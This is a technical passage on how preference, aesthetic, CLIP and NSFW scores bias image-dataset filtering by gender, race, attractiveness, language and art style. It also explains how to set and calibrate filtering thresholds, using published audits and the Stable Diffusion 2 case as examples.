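Here ε is the noise, *p* the prompt, *G* the generator and *R* the score. ∇ is the direction in which the bracketed expression rises fastest, and η is the step size. *K* keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, and λ sets the weight of the score. The generator doesn't change. The researchers took 100 steps per picture with three fast generators: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. If a score measured only quality, the picture should improve while the person in it stays much the same.

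The first experiment tested for sexualised pictures. Its 504 prompts asked for a "full body photo" of a female or male person. Some also specified one of six ethnic groups, one of 35 everyday situations such as riding a bike or holding a spoon, or both, in every possible combination. Freepik's detector classified each picture before and after the 100 steps, and every level above "neutral" counted as NSFW.

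PickScore raised the NSFW rate more than any other score, by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. With PixArt-α, the rise was 25 points. In some published examples, a clothed woman loses her clothes over successive steps without any such instruction in the prompt. ImageReward and the aesthetic score had a similar gender gap with SD-Turbo.

The detector may account for part of the gap, since its false positive rates for women and men are unknown. If it wrongly flags some women both before and after the steps, those errors don't add to the increase, but if it reacts more strongly to bare skin on women, it would exaggerate the increase. The researchers therefore also measured bare skin without an NSFW detector. With PickScore, the share of bare skin rose 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male ones, close to the ratio of 2.7 for the NSFW rate,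 so the detector is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The second experiment was about race. The researchers first searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian female doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor". They did this for combinations of 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders, in two stages of 200 steps guided by reference pictures. Then they raised each score as before, with a prompt that named only the occupation and what the person was doing.

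They classified the people in the pictures using the Chicago Face Database, a collection of portraits of real people who reported their own race and gender. They averaged the CLIP vectors of the portraits in each group and assigned every generated picture to the group with the closest average. The race labels describe perceived race, since generated people can't report their own.

| Score raised | Non-White subjects classified as White afterwards |
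|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Subjects who started as White nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the female subjects male, and CLIP more than 26%.

These starting points were unusual, because the researchers had to search for noise that gave a result the generator seldom produces for that prompt. Almost any change might return the picture to the generator's usual doctor, who may well be White. But that can't fully explain the results, because the three scores gave very different rates, and the non-White subjects kept their perceived race more often when the researchers lowered the scores instead of raising them. Another weakness is that the researchers classified the images with CLIP, and HPS is built on CLIP, so the steps may have changed the CLIP vector more than the visible face. ImageReward is built on a different model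 and still changed 76.1%.

### Why filtering is a milder test

Changing pictures to raise a score exaggerates the score's tendencies much more than filtering with it does. A filter can only choose among pictures the generator has already made, while the 100 steps create new pictures, each building on the last, so even a slight tendency in the score can lead to a picture the generator would almost never produce by chance. A team that filters with HPS shouldn't expect to lose 89% of its non-White subjects, and filtering with PickScore won't raise the NSFW rate by 19 points unless the pool already contains enough NSFW pictures.

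The two experiments show what a score favours, but not how much a filter would change a dataset. To estimate that, researchers have to score existing pictures and compare the scores between groups.

### Scores for matched pictures

*Bias at the End of the Score* also does this, with sets of pictures that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person. The pictures come from three existing datasets. CausalFace contains generated faces, while SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people at work or in other surroundings. Each picture was paired with prompts such as "A photo of a nurse" or "A photo of a dishonest person", which name no race or gender. The researchers then fitted a regression for each score, dataset and prompt:

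score ≈ β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

They had rescaled the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so β₂ is the score gap between women and men, measured in standard deviations. If gender did not affect a score, β₂ would be close to 0.

Occupations produced the largest gender gaps. On average across the scores, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gap for the faces in CausalFace named an occupation. Faces of the gender that makes up most of an occupation's US workforce tended to score higher for it. The exceptions all favoured men, whose faces scored higher for quite a few occupations with a female majority.

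A team that generates pictures for "a photo of a nurse" and keeps the ones with the highest scores will therefore tend to lose male nurses, and its dataset will show occupations as more segregated by gender than the generator made them. Ranking pictures within each prompt doesn't help, because the gap is between pictures for the same prompt. Occupational gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where a uniform or a workplace also shows what the person does, so portraits are probably more at risk than full scenes.

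To compare races, the researchers ranked the pictures in each matched set by score. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people first and those of Asian people last, even for prompts such as "dishonest". CLIP generally ranked pictures of Black people last. VQAScore ranked pictures of White people first when the prompt was flattering and much lower when it was not, so filtering with it could remove more pictures of Black people for "an honest person" and more pictures of White people for "a dishonest person".

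### A second test gives different results for race

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, ran a similar test with larger scenes. They used FLUX to generate 100 pictures for each combination of gender, ethnic group and activity, covering seven ethnic groups and 42 activities such as baking, fishing and reading. Three people checked a sample of 100 pictures, and at least two of the three agreed that the picture showed the right attributes in 97 cases. To measure the gender gap, the team scored each picture with a prompt that left out the gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen".

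For ethnicity, they also left the group out of the prompt, then converted the seven groups' average scores into shares that add up to 100%. Equal scores would give each group 14.3%. The shares in the table are calculated from the published differences from 14.3%.

| Score | Gender gap in standard deviations | Share for White people | Highest share | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Women higher by 0.07 | 16.1% | White, 16.1% | Indian, 11.3% |
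| HPSv2.0 | Men higher by 0.60 | 10.1% | Middle Eastern, 17.4% | White, 10.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | Women higher by 0.10 | 12.4% | Latino, 18.1% | Black, 11.1% |
| PickScore | Women higher by 0.12 | 15.0% | East Asian, 17.4% | Indian, 10.4% |

HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest scores of the seven groups, while the first audit found that HPS ranked them highest. The two HPS versions also have opposite gender gaps, despite their shared design. The studies' results may differ because one used many portraits and the other used pictures of people in the middle of an activity. A team can't assume that a racial bias reported for a score will hold for its own images.

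Suppose a filter keeps the highest-scoring 30% of pictures for each prompt, half of the pictures show women, and each group's scores follow a bell curve. With HPSv2.0's gender gap of 0.60, the filter would keep about 40% of the pictures of men and 20% of those of women. With PickScore's gap of 0.12, it would keep about 32% of the pictures of women and 28% of those of men. PickScore's gap also differed between ethnic groups. It was 0.35 in favour of women for Latino people and 0.15 in favour of men for Indian people.

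Cai and colleagues trace the gaps to the people whose choices trained the scores. They looked for pairs of pictures with a man in one and a woman in the other. In HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2.0, annotators chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, users chose the woman more often for 11 of 18, which is close enough to half that it could easily be chance.

### How well the pictures match

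Matched pictures also differ in ways unrelated to race or gender. In the first audit's datasets, only one person in a pair may have earrings or facial hair, and the background can change slightly. The researchers acknowledge this and add that perfect matches don't exist, especially for race. If the generator also drew some groups less sharply than others, even a score that measured only image quality would differ between groups.

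This objection is weak for the occupational results, because the faces in CausalFace were the same for every occupation. Any difference in sharpness, lighting or background between the women's and the men's pictures would move all the gaps in the same direction, so it can't explain why women score higher for one occupation and men for another. The objection is also weak for the VQAScore result, where the order changed between flattering and unflattering prompts.

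The objection is much stronger for HPS and ImageReward, which ranked White people first whatever the prompt. Better lighting or sharper faces in the images of White people would produce the same constant advantage. The different ranking in the scenes by Cai and colleagues adds to the doubt.

If a generator draws Asian faces less sharply, even a fair quality score will remove more of them, and the dataset will contain fewer Asian people than the team planned. The team can measure this loss without knowing its cause, but it needs to know the cause to fix it, because a different score would not solve a problem that begins in the generator.

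### Attractive faces

Matched pictures can differ in how attractive the person looks. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested how such differences affect scores by editing one attribute of a face at a time. They took 100 celebrity portraits and used software to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes, such as pale skin, a pointy nose or attractiveness, by four random amounts. They then scored the resulting 16,000 pictures with the caption "a photo of a face".

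| Score | Correlation with attractiveness | Rank among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS, another preference score | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

For PickScore, the next strongest attributes were a young face (0.56) and an oval face (0.55). Attractiveness was not among the five strongest attributes for the LAION aesthetic score or for CLIP. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started from CLIP, so their preference training probably added the tendency to favour attractive faces.

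The editing software learned each attribute from labelled celebrity photographs, so making a face "more attractive" may also have made it younger or the picture cleaner. To rule out editing faults, Mannering and colleagues used real photographs. They focused on HPSv3 because it is the only one of these preference scores trained partly on real photographs. Its correlation with attractiveness was 0.35 in each of two collections, which is weaker than with edited faces.

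They found the same tendency in people. In a survey, 47 participants ranked sets of four faces. They were told that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Of two real photographs, participants tended to rank the one with the face they found more attractive higher. They did this even when asked to judge image quality, though the effect was larger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. Pick-a-Pic's users chose the image they personally preferred, while ImageReward's annotators followed set criteria. That may be why ImageReward has the weakest correlation, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

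In a last experiment, closer to ordinary filtering, the team generated 10,000 faces with each of five generators, using varied prompts that didn't mention attractiveness, and scored each face against the prompt that produced it. PickScore's correlation with predicted attractiveness was between 0.13 and 0.25. If a filter kept the 30% of such a pool with the highest PickScores and the relationship were roughly linear, the average attractiveness of the faces would rise moderately, by 0.15 to 0.29 standard deviations.

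The effect can also work against the prompt. When Mannering and colleagues raised the HPSv2.1 score by adjusting the starting noise for "a photo of an unattractive face", the average predicted attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. As with the other noise experiments, a filter would have a weaker effect, but it could still remove the faces that best matched such a prompt.

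Attractiveness may also explain part of the gender and race gaps. If a generator produces attractive women and ordinary-looking men, a score that rises with attractiveness will be higher for the women even if gender itself has no effect. None of these studies separates the two effects for the matched pictures.

### Whom a CLIP filter removed from a web dataset

*Who's in and who's out?* studies a filter used in practice. It repeats the CLIP filtering from DataComp, a public benchmark for building image-text datasets, on 12.8 million pairs from the web. The filter keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest cosine similarity, which left 3.84 million pairs and set the threshold at 0.243 for the CLIP version used.

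The pool has no demographic information about the people in the pictures, so the researchers estimated it in several ways. They searched the texts for words such as "woman", "gay" or "Muslim". They also ran Amazon's face analysis software on 100,000 images and used its estimates of gender and age for the roughly 11,000 images with exactly one face.

Pairs whose text mentioned LGBTQ+ identities passed the filter less often than those that mentioned other identities. Among images with one face, the pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for men than for women. There were 42% more images of men than of women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. A second method, which compared the CLIP vectors of the faces with portraits of people who had reported their own gender, gave a pass rate of 28% for men and 25% for women.

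Among people under 20, girls and young women passed more often than boys and young men, but among people over 20, men passed more often. Older women were among the groups with especially low pass rates. Comparing only the totals for women and men would hide the opposite pattern in the under-20 group.

The text search gives a different impression of how the filter treats women. Of the pairs whose text contained "woman" or "women", 61% passed, about twice the overall rate. One likely reason is that these captions are usually in English and describe the picture, while much of the pool has captions in other languages or just file names. Counting words in captions therefore can't replace counting people in images.

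In the comparison of CLIP vectors, images of Asian people passed the filter least often, followed by images of White, Latino and Black people. White people made up 67% of the faces before filtering, so they were still the majority afterwards.

Texts that fit a gender stereotype also passed more often. Texts with "technology" or "career" passed more often when they mentioned a man than a woman, and the reverse was true for texts with "queen" or "girl".

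### The Western bias and the role of language

The same audit found that the filter favoured Western countries. Pages with Western country domains or servers in Western countries generally passed more often than others, and British and American news sites did better than news sites elsewhere.

Language explains much of this. English texts made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed the filter. Since 30% of all texts passed, about 20% of those in other languages must have passed. English therefore rose to about 57% of the filtered dataset. The version of CLIP in the filter was trained on English texts, so it scores captions in Thai or Arabic much less accurately. Among non-English texts, those in Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the highest pass rates. These languages are all related to English to some degree.

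The gap between regions was smaller among English texts alone, and some non-Western countries had high pass rates. A team that writes all its prompts in English can therefore expect a weaker Western bias than DataComp had. If a team writes prompts in several languages and scores the images with an English CLIP model, it will probably lose most of the images for the languages CLIP handles worst, even when they match their prompts well.

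Differences in caption quality can also skew pass rates for web images, because one group's pictures may come from sites with more careful captions. Stock photo sites, whose captions are usually precise, had a pass rate 20 percentage points higher than the next category of website. Differences between websites don't affect generated images, because the prompt serves as the caption. The associations CLIP has learned between words and pictures still affect their scores.

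### Explicit material that two filters left behind

DataComp had removed NSFW images and texts from the pool before the CLIP filter ran. *Who's in and who's out?* checks what remained, using a commercial service that sorts websites into categories. Of about 400,000 image-text pairs, 4,104 came from sites in an NSFW category, which included violence and extremism as well as pornography. The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of these.

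A picture from such a site can be harmless, so the researchers read the 4,104 texts. They found 211 with sexually explicit wording, of which 11 passed the CLIP filter. Some of the texts contained words such as "teen" and "schoolgirl", and the researchers chose not to open the pictures. The evidence therefore comes from texts and websites, and nobody has confirmed how many of the pictures were explicit.

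Even so, the researchers estimate that 6.3 to 7.2 million of the 12.8 billion pairs in the full pool have explicit texts, and that 250,000 to 450,000 of these would pass the CLIP filter. The second range is too narrow for an estimate based on eleven cases. A Wilson interval gives about 200,000 to 630,000.

The NSFW filter's recall can't be calculated from the audit, which doesn't count what that filter had already removed. The audit does show that an alignment score is no substitute for an NSFW detector. A CLIP filter measures only how well a picture matches its caption, so an explicit picture with an accurate explicit caption scores well. In this sample only 5% of the explicit texts passed, compared with 30% overall, but that may be because captions on sites with explicit content are often poor descriptions. An explicit picture generated from an explicit prompt would probably score well.

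### What the LAION aesthetic score rates highly

An aesthetic score depends only on the image, not on the prompt. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) tested LAION's widely used score, which runs from 1 to 10. They began with about 1.2 billion web images with English captions, all of which had scored at least 4.5. Around 625,000 of these scored 6.5 or more, and researchers often use that subset as high-quality training data for image generators.

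For each identity word, they compared how often it appeared in the captions of the high-scoring subset with how often one would expect it by chance. Their measure is the pointwise mutual information,

PMI = log [*P*(word and high score) / (*P*(word) × *P*(high score))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is 0 if the word and the score are unrelated, positive if they occur together more often than chance predicts, and negative if less often. "Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of the identity words. Words for men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims had negative values, while words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians had positive ones.

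In the high-scoring subset, 15,706 captions mentioned women, but only 102 contained "gay", 20 "lesbian" and 9 "transgender", and none contained "non-binary". A model trained only on this subset would have almost no captions from which to learn "lesbian", "transgender" or "non-binary".

The CLIP audit found that captions are an imperfect guide to what a picture shows. People may write "woman" where they wouldn't write "man", and captions seldom mention that someone is White. More than half of the high-scoring images came from 25 web domains. Many of these are sites where artists and photographers show or sell their work, so part of the result may reflect what is popular there.

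### Museum pieces and paintings

To test the score on art, Taylor and colleagues used it to rate 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more.

| Department | Pictures | Scored 6.5 or more | Scored 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 | 483 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 | 1,240 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 49 | 474 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 15 | 548 |
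| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 1 | 12 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 | 15 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 0 | 3 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 | 7 |

No African, Islamic or Egyptian work scored 6.5 or higher. If high scores were spread evenly across the museum, the department that includes Africa would have about 4 such works and the Islamic and Egyptian departments about 9 each, so chance is unlikely to explain their absence.

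Taylor and colleagues describe this as a Western bias, but judging by the table, the type of object matters at least as much. Greek and Roman art also had no picture above 6.5, and it had the lowest median score in the museum. European sculpture and decorative arts had one in 37,709. Of the 177 high-scoring works, 72 were oil paintings, 60 were Japanese woodblock prints, 26 were watercolours and 15 were photographs. The score favours flat pictures of landscapes and people over photographs of objects, and the museum's African and Egyptian collections are mostly objects. A fairer test for cultural bias would compare paintings with paintings, but that is hard to do with these departments.

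The filter has the same effect in either case. If a team generates pictures of masks, pottery and carvings from many cultures and keeps only those with a high aesthetic score, it will discard most of them. Lowering the threshold to 5.5 would only partly solve the problem, because the filter would still remove more than half of the pictures from every department except European Paintings.

Paintings from the online collection WikiArt show the effect of style more clearly, because nearly all the works in that collection are flat. The percentages here are calculated from the published counts.

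| Type of painting | Number | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 11.7% |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 4.9% |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 3.8% |
| Illustration | 1,902 | 0.6% |
| Nude | 1,923 | 0.2% |
| Abstract | 4,968 | 0% |

The differences between artists were even larger. Edouard Cortès, a French painter of street scenes, had 208 of 214 works above 6.5, Pablo Picasso had 1 of 762, and Salvador Dalí had none of 479. A team that uses this score to filter pictures in the style of Cubism or Surrealism will lose most of them, including those that match their prompts perfectly.

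How LAION made the score explains some of this. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, trained a small network on CLIP vectors and three sets of rated images. About 60% of the images were photographs from an English-language photography contest site. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 volunteers, and the 50 most active volunteers gave 87% of those ratings. The rest were pictures with logos or text, rated by 18 people. Schuhmann chose the design and the mix of data partly according to which results he liked best. The contest photographs also introduced an error, because site members had rated how well each one suited a theme, but Schuhmann used their ratings as a general measure of beauty.

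### Preference scores and NSFW detectors pull in different directions

Many teams use an NSFW detector together with a preference score. The detector can remove harmless pictures of women, while the preference score favours the more revealing ones among those that remain. Leu and colleagues found that LAION's classifier wrongly removed ordinary pictures of women much more often than pictures of men. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* found that two of the three detectors it tested wrongly flagged significantly more artistic nudes of women than of men. PickScore rose as pictures of women became more sexualised.

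This is an inference from separate studies. Nobody seems to have run both filters on the same pool of images and counted which pictures of women were left. The evidence about PickScore also comes from the harsher noise test, which used a different NSFW detector from those that Leu and colleagues audited. Measuring how much PickScore favours revealing pictures when used as a filter would require a direct comparison of ordinary and revealing pictures of the same woman for the same prompt.

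An invented example shows why the two errors don't simply cancel out. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 suitable pictures of men and 1,000 of women, and 200 of the women wear revealing but acceptable clothes. The detector wrongly flags 1% of the men, 15% of the women in ordinary clothes and 40% of those in revealing ones. The preference filter then keeps 43% of the men, 40% of the women in ordinary clothes and 60% of those in revealing ones.

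| | Before filtering | After the NSFW detector | After the preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 990 | 426 |
| Women in ordinary clothes | 800 | 680 | 272 |
| Women in revealing clothes | 200 | 120 | 72 |

Filtering reduces the share of women in the dataset from 50% to 45%, while the share of women's pictures that show revealing clothes barely changes, from 20% to 21%. A team that checked only the share of revealing pictures would miss the drop in women. With a stricter preference filter or a weaker detector, the share of revealing pictures would rise as well.

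Combining the detector with a preference score also makes the detector's misses more harmful. Suppose a generator makes four candidates for a prompt about a woman on a beach, one of them is explicit, and the detector lets it through. If PickScore then selects one image, the explicit one may have a better than one-in-four chance of entering the dataset. The explicit images that Pick-a-Pic's users chose are also evidence for this.

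The conflict depends on which tools a team uses. Stable Diffusion's checker had almost no gender gap on one of the two datasets in the audit by Leu and colleagues, and HPSv2.0 gave higher scores to images of men. A team that combined HPSv2.0 with LAION's NSFW classifier could lose images of women at both steps. Captions that mention women were common among the web images that the LAION aesthetic score rated highest, yet only 3 of the 1,923 nude paintings from WikiArt scored 6.5 or higher. A score can therefore favour pictures of women without favouring nudity.

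## Setting the threshold and combining several filters

Most NSFW detectors and preference scores give each image a number, and the team building the dataset has to decide how to use it. The team can use the developer's default threshold, set its own, keep a fixed percentage of the images, or keep all of them and give the better ones more weight in training. The same detector can produce very different datasets depending on this decision, as Stability AI found in 2022.

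### Stable Diffusion 2: from 0.1 to 0.98

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on part of LAION-5B. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company filtered the images with LAION's CLIP-based NSFW detector at a "conservative" threshold of 0.1 and required an aesthetic score of at least 4.5. The detector's scores run from 0 to 1, so this threshold also removes images that the detector rates as fairly safe.

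The company considered missing an explicit image a very serious error. Fortune (2022) reports that its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users the company had to prevent either pornographic images or images of children, because allowing both would be disastrous.

The filter also removed many harmless pictures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. This fits the audit by Leu and colleagues, in which the same detector wrongly flagged many pictures of women even at a threshold of 0.7.

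Version 2.1 raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* shows that the 512-pixel model trained for 1.4 million steps at the old threshold and then another 220,000 at the new one. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* records that the 768-pixel model trained for another 55,000 steps at 0.1 and then 155,000 at 0.98.

Stability AI says the new setting still removed adult content and produced fewer false positives. Neither the release notes nor the model cards give the number of images each threshold removed or the number removed by mistake. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many explicit images scored between 0.1 and 0.98, or whether a threshold of 0.5 would have restored most of the images of people at a lower risk.

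### The cost of a miss and of a wrong removal

A team can make this trade-off explicit by giving each mistake a cost. Let *c*_FN be the cost of keeping an unsuitable image (a false negative) and *c*_FP the cost of removing a suitable one (a false positive). If an image is unsuitable with probability *p*, keeping it costs *p* × *c*_FN on average, and removing it costs (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP. Removing it is cheaper when

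*p* > *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrong removal. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the team should remove every image whose probability of being unsuitable exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

The two detectors in the earlier examples can serve as one detector at two thresholds. With the higher threshold, it has 70% recall and a 1% false positive rate. With the lower one, it has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The two thresholds divide the pool of 100,000 images into three bands:

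| Score | Images | Unsuitable | Share unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the higher threshold | 2,380 | 1,400 | 59% |
| Between the thresholds | 4,320 | 400 | 9% |
| Below the lower threshold | 93,300 | 200 | 0.2% |

If keeping an unsuitable image is 50 times as bad as removing a suitable one, the limit is 2%, so the team should remove the middle band too. If it is 5 times as bad, the limit is 17%, and the team should keep the middle band. The two options are equally bad at a ratio of 9.8, because the middle band contains 9.8 suitable images for every unsuitable one.

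Overall precision is a poor guide to whether to lower the threshold. It is 27% at the lower threshold, but only 9% of the additional removals are correct. A team considering a lower threshold should label a sample of the additional images it would remove.

Errors can be weighted differently for different images. Losing a suitable picture matters more in a group with only a few hundred, and a missed sex scene is probably worse than a missed nude statue. How much a miss matters also depends on what other safeguards the finished model will have. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) tested a method that steers a generator away from unsafe content while it makes a picture. Applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method reduced inappropriate output more than the dataset filtering of version 2 did, and using both worked best. The weighting rule does not apply to suspected child sexual abuse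 material, where the law determines what a team must do.

### When a score of 0.5 means a 2% chance

The cost rule requires a probability, but a detector's raw score usually isn't one. Scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that about 20% of the images that score 0.2 are unsuitable. Scores are often miscalibrated because the detector's training data contained a much larger share of unsuitable images than the pool does.

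*DataComp* (2023), the paper behind the DataComp benchmark, describes a retrained version of LAION's detector. Its training set had 682,000 images, and roughly half were NSFW. Suppose that its score *s* would be a correct probability in a pool with that base rate, *b*₀. In a pool with a different base rate *b*, the correct probability *p* follows from

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *s* / (1 − *s*) × [*b* / (1 − *b*)] / [*b*₀ / (1 − *b*₀)]

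With *b*₀ = 50% and *b* = 2%, the last factor is 1/49. A score of 0.5 then means odds of 1 to 49, or a 2% chance that the image is unsuitable.

LAION's detector, counting the retrained version, has been used at four quite different thresholds. The last column shows the cost ratio at which each threshold would be the right choice if 2% of the images in the pool were unsuitable.

| Threshold | Used by | Probability at the threshold | Cost of a miss, in wrong removals |
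|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.0, *DataComp* | 0.2% | 441 |
| 0.5 | NVIDIA, as its default | 2% | 49 |
| 0.7 | Leu and colleagues | 4.5% | 21 |
| 0.98 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 50% | 1 |

These probabilities are only an illustration. They hold only if the score was calibrated on its training data, which nobody seems to have checked, and if the unsuitable images in the pool resemble those in the training set. But they show that 0.5 isn't a neutral midpoint and that 0.98 is less extreme than it looks.

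Calibrating the score on the team's own images is safer. If the team has saved the scores and weights of its labelled sample, it can divide the images into score bands and calculate the weighted share of unsuitable images in each, as in the table of three bands. It can also fit a smooth curve through the shares. A band belongs below the threshold if its share is under the limit from the cost rule. For a limit of 2%, finding no unsuitable images among about 150 chosen at random from the band is enough to show this.

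*DataComp* used a cheaper method, choosing its threshold by comparison with Google's SafeSearch detector, which labeled 40,000 random images from the pool. It chose 0.1 because that gave high recall relative to those labels. The method works at any scale, but if both detectors miss the same painted nudes, the measured recall doesn't count those misses.

Using the developer's default threshold avoids this work and makes the dataset easier to compare with others. It is a reasonable starting point, but the developer chose it without knowing the team's base rate or how much each kind of error matters to the team.

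### A fixed score or a percentage of the pool

Alignment, preference and aesthetic scores are seldom probabilities. Teams usually keep either every image above a fixed score or a fixed top percentage of the images.

A fixed threshold applies the same standard to every batch, so more images pass when the generator improves. But the threshold is only meaningful for the scoring model it was chosen for. *DataComp* needed a cosine similarity threshold of 0.604 with a specialised model and 0.96 with CLIP to detect near-duplicate images at 90% precision. At those thresholds, the specialised model found 80% of the duplicates and CLIP found 2%.

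*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde et al., 2025) used a fixed aesthetic threshold chosen by visual inspection. The team divided 39.1 million web images into ten score bands, looked at samples from each, and kept the top five, which set the threshold at 4.73. This method is quick and shows which kinds of images score highly, but the threshold falls in the densest part of the distribution. The band just below it held 10.5 million images and the band just above it 20.2 million, so moving the threshold by 0.1 would add or remove some two to three million images that look much like others with nearby scores.

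Keeping a fixed percentage of the images makes the size of the dataset predictable and doesn't depend on the scale of the score. But the score an image needs to pass depends on the other images in the pool. If a team keeps the top 30% of 100,000 images, it gets 30,000. If it then adds 50,000 worthless images that all score lower, it gets 45,000, and the extra 15,000 are images that it would have rejected before.

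Setting an NSFW detector's threshold to remove a fixed percentage of images is a bad choice, because the number of unsuitable images doesn't depend on the percentage chosen. If 5% of a pool is unsuitable, removing the highest-scoring 2% can catch at most two fifths of the unsuitable images.

### Ranking within a prompt or a class

Baseline preference scores differ between prompts, so generating several images for each prompt and keeping the best one or two works better than applying one threshold to the whole pool. The baseline doesn't affect how images for the same prompt rank against each other. In the earlier example with five apples and five foxes, keeping the top three images for each prompt would select exactly the six good ones.

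Ranking within a prompt also preserves the mix of prompts, since every prompt contributes the same number of images. But this means a prompt that the generator can't handle still contributes its least bad image, while a prompt with five excellent images loses some of them. A team can solve the first problem by adding a check that evaluates each image separately, such as a vision-language model with a checklist, as in Fine-T2I.

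If there is only one image per prompt, the team can rank images within classes such as portraits, icons and night scenes. Keeping the top 30% of each class leaves the proportions between classes unchanged. This is fair if icons score lower than equally good images from other classes. If the icons are worse, the team keeps some bad ones, which may still be better than having hardly any.

Neither method removes a bias between images for the same prompt. Suppose a prompt produces one picture of a man and one of a woman, and the team keeps the one with the higher HPSv2.0 score. Cai and colleagues measured a gap of 0.60 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the team would keep the picture of the man about 66% of the time.

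### How a strict threshold enlarges a small gap

Suppose two groups start with the same number of images and have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, but the second group scores 0.3 standard deviations lower on average.

| First group kept | Second group kept | Second group's share of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83.7% | 48% |
| 50% | 38.2% | 43% |
| 30% | 20.5% | 41% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 34% |
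| 1% | 0.4% | 30% |

The gap between the groups is the same in every row. It hardly matters at a lenient threshold, but at a strict one the second group loses more than half of its share relative to the first because of the shape of the bell curve. At a score *x*, measured in standard deviations above the first group's average, the second group has exp(−0.3*x* − 0.045) times as many images as the first. This factor falls as *x* rises, so the second group makes up a smaller share of the images at higher scores.

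A team can use the same calculation to predict what a stricter filter would do. In *Who's in and who's out?*, the CLIP filter passed 28% of the men's faces and 25% of the women's by one method, a gap of about 0.09 standard deviations under the bell-curve assumption. With that gap, a filter that passed 5% of the men's faces would pass 4.1% of the women's. Women would be 18% less likely than men to pass, compared with 11% at the original threshold.

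Differences in spread have a similar effect, which comparing average scores would not reveal. If two groups have the same average but the second group's scores vary 10% less, a threshold that keeps 30% of the first group's images keeps 28% of the second's, and one that keeps 5% of the first group's keeps 3.4% of the second's.

### When a slightly higher threshold removes most of the images

In *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision*, Duong, Xiong and colleagues (2026) publish retention figures for five thresholds, which few teams do. They started with construction-site photographs from three existing datasets and used software to make 11 versions of each scene, with rain, snow, fog, darkness or a more distant view. To check that a version still showed the same scene, they used DINOv3, an image model, to turn it and the original into vectors, then calculated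 the cosine similarity between the two.

A scene stayed in the dataset only if eight specific versions of it all reached the threshold. The other three (heavy rain, rain at night and snow at night) were exempt. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Threshold | ConstructionSite 10k | SODA | SODA-KTSH | Scenes kept | SODA's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3,995 | 3,214 | 2,618 | 9,827 | 33% |
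| 0.75 | 3,485 | 2,545 | 2,284 | 8,314 | 31% |
| 0.80 | 2,738 | 1,635 | 1,694 | 6,067 | 27% |
| 0.85 (chosen) | 1,586 | 608 | 915 | 3,109 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 406 | 65 | 217 | 688 | 9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 removes 15% of the scenes, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 removes 78%. SODA loses 89%, and the other two sources lose about 75% each. SODA is also the source with labelled boxes for 15 kinds of worker, material and equipment, so a threshold of 0.90 would remove most of those labels.

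Requiring all eight versions of a scene to pass makes the drop steeper. If each version independently had a 90% chance of passing, 43% of the scenes would survive. At 75%, only 10% would, which is a drop of more than three quarters in the number of surviving scenes.

Duong and colleagues chose 0.85 by looking at the distribution of similarities and at these counts. In the table, SODA's share has already fallen from 33% to 20% at that threshold. Without human labels, the table can't show which threshold separates good versions from bad ones.

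### MONET removes an image if any of three detectors flags it

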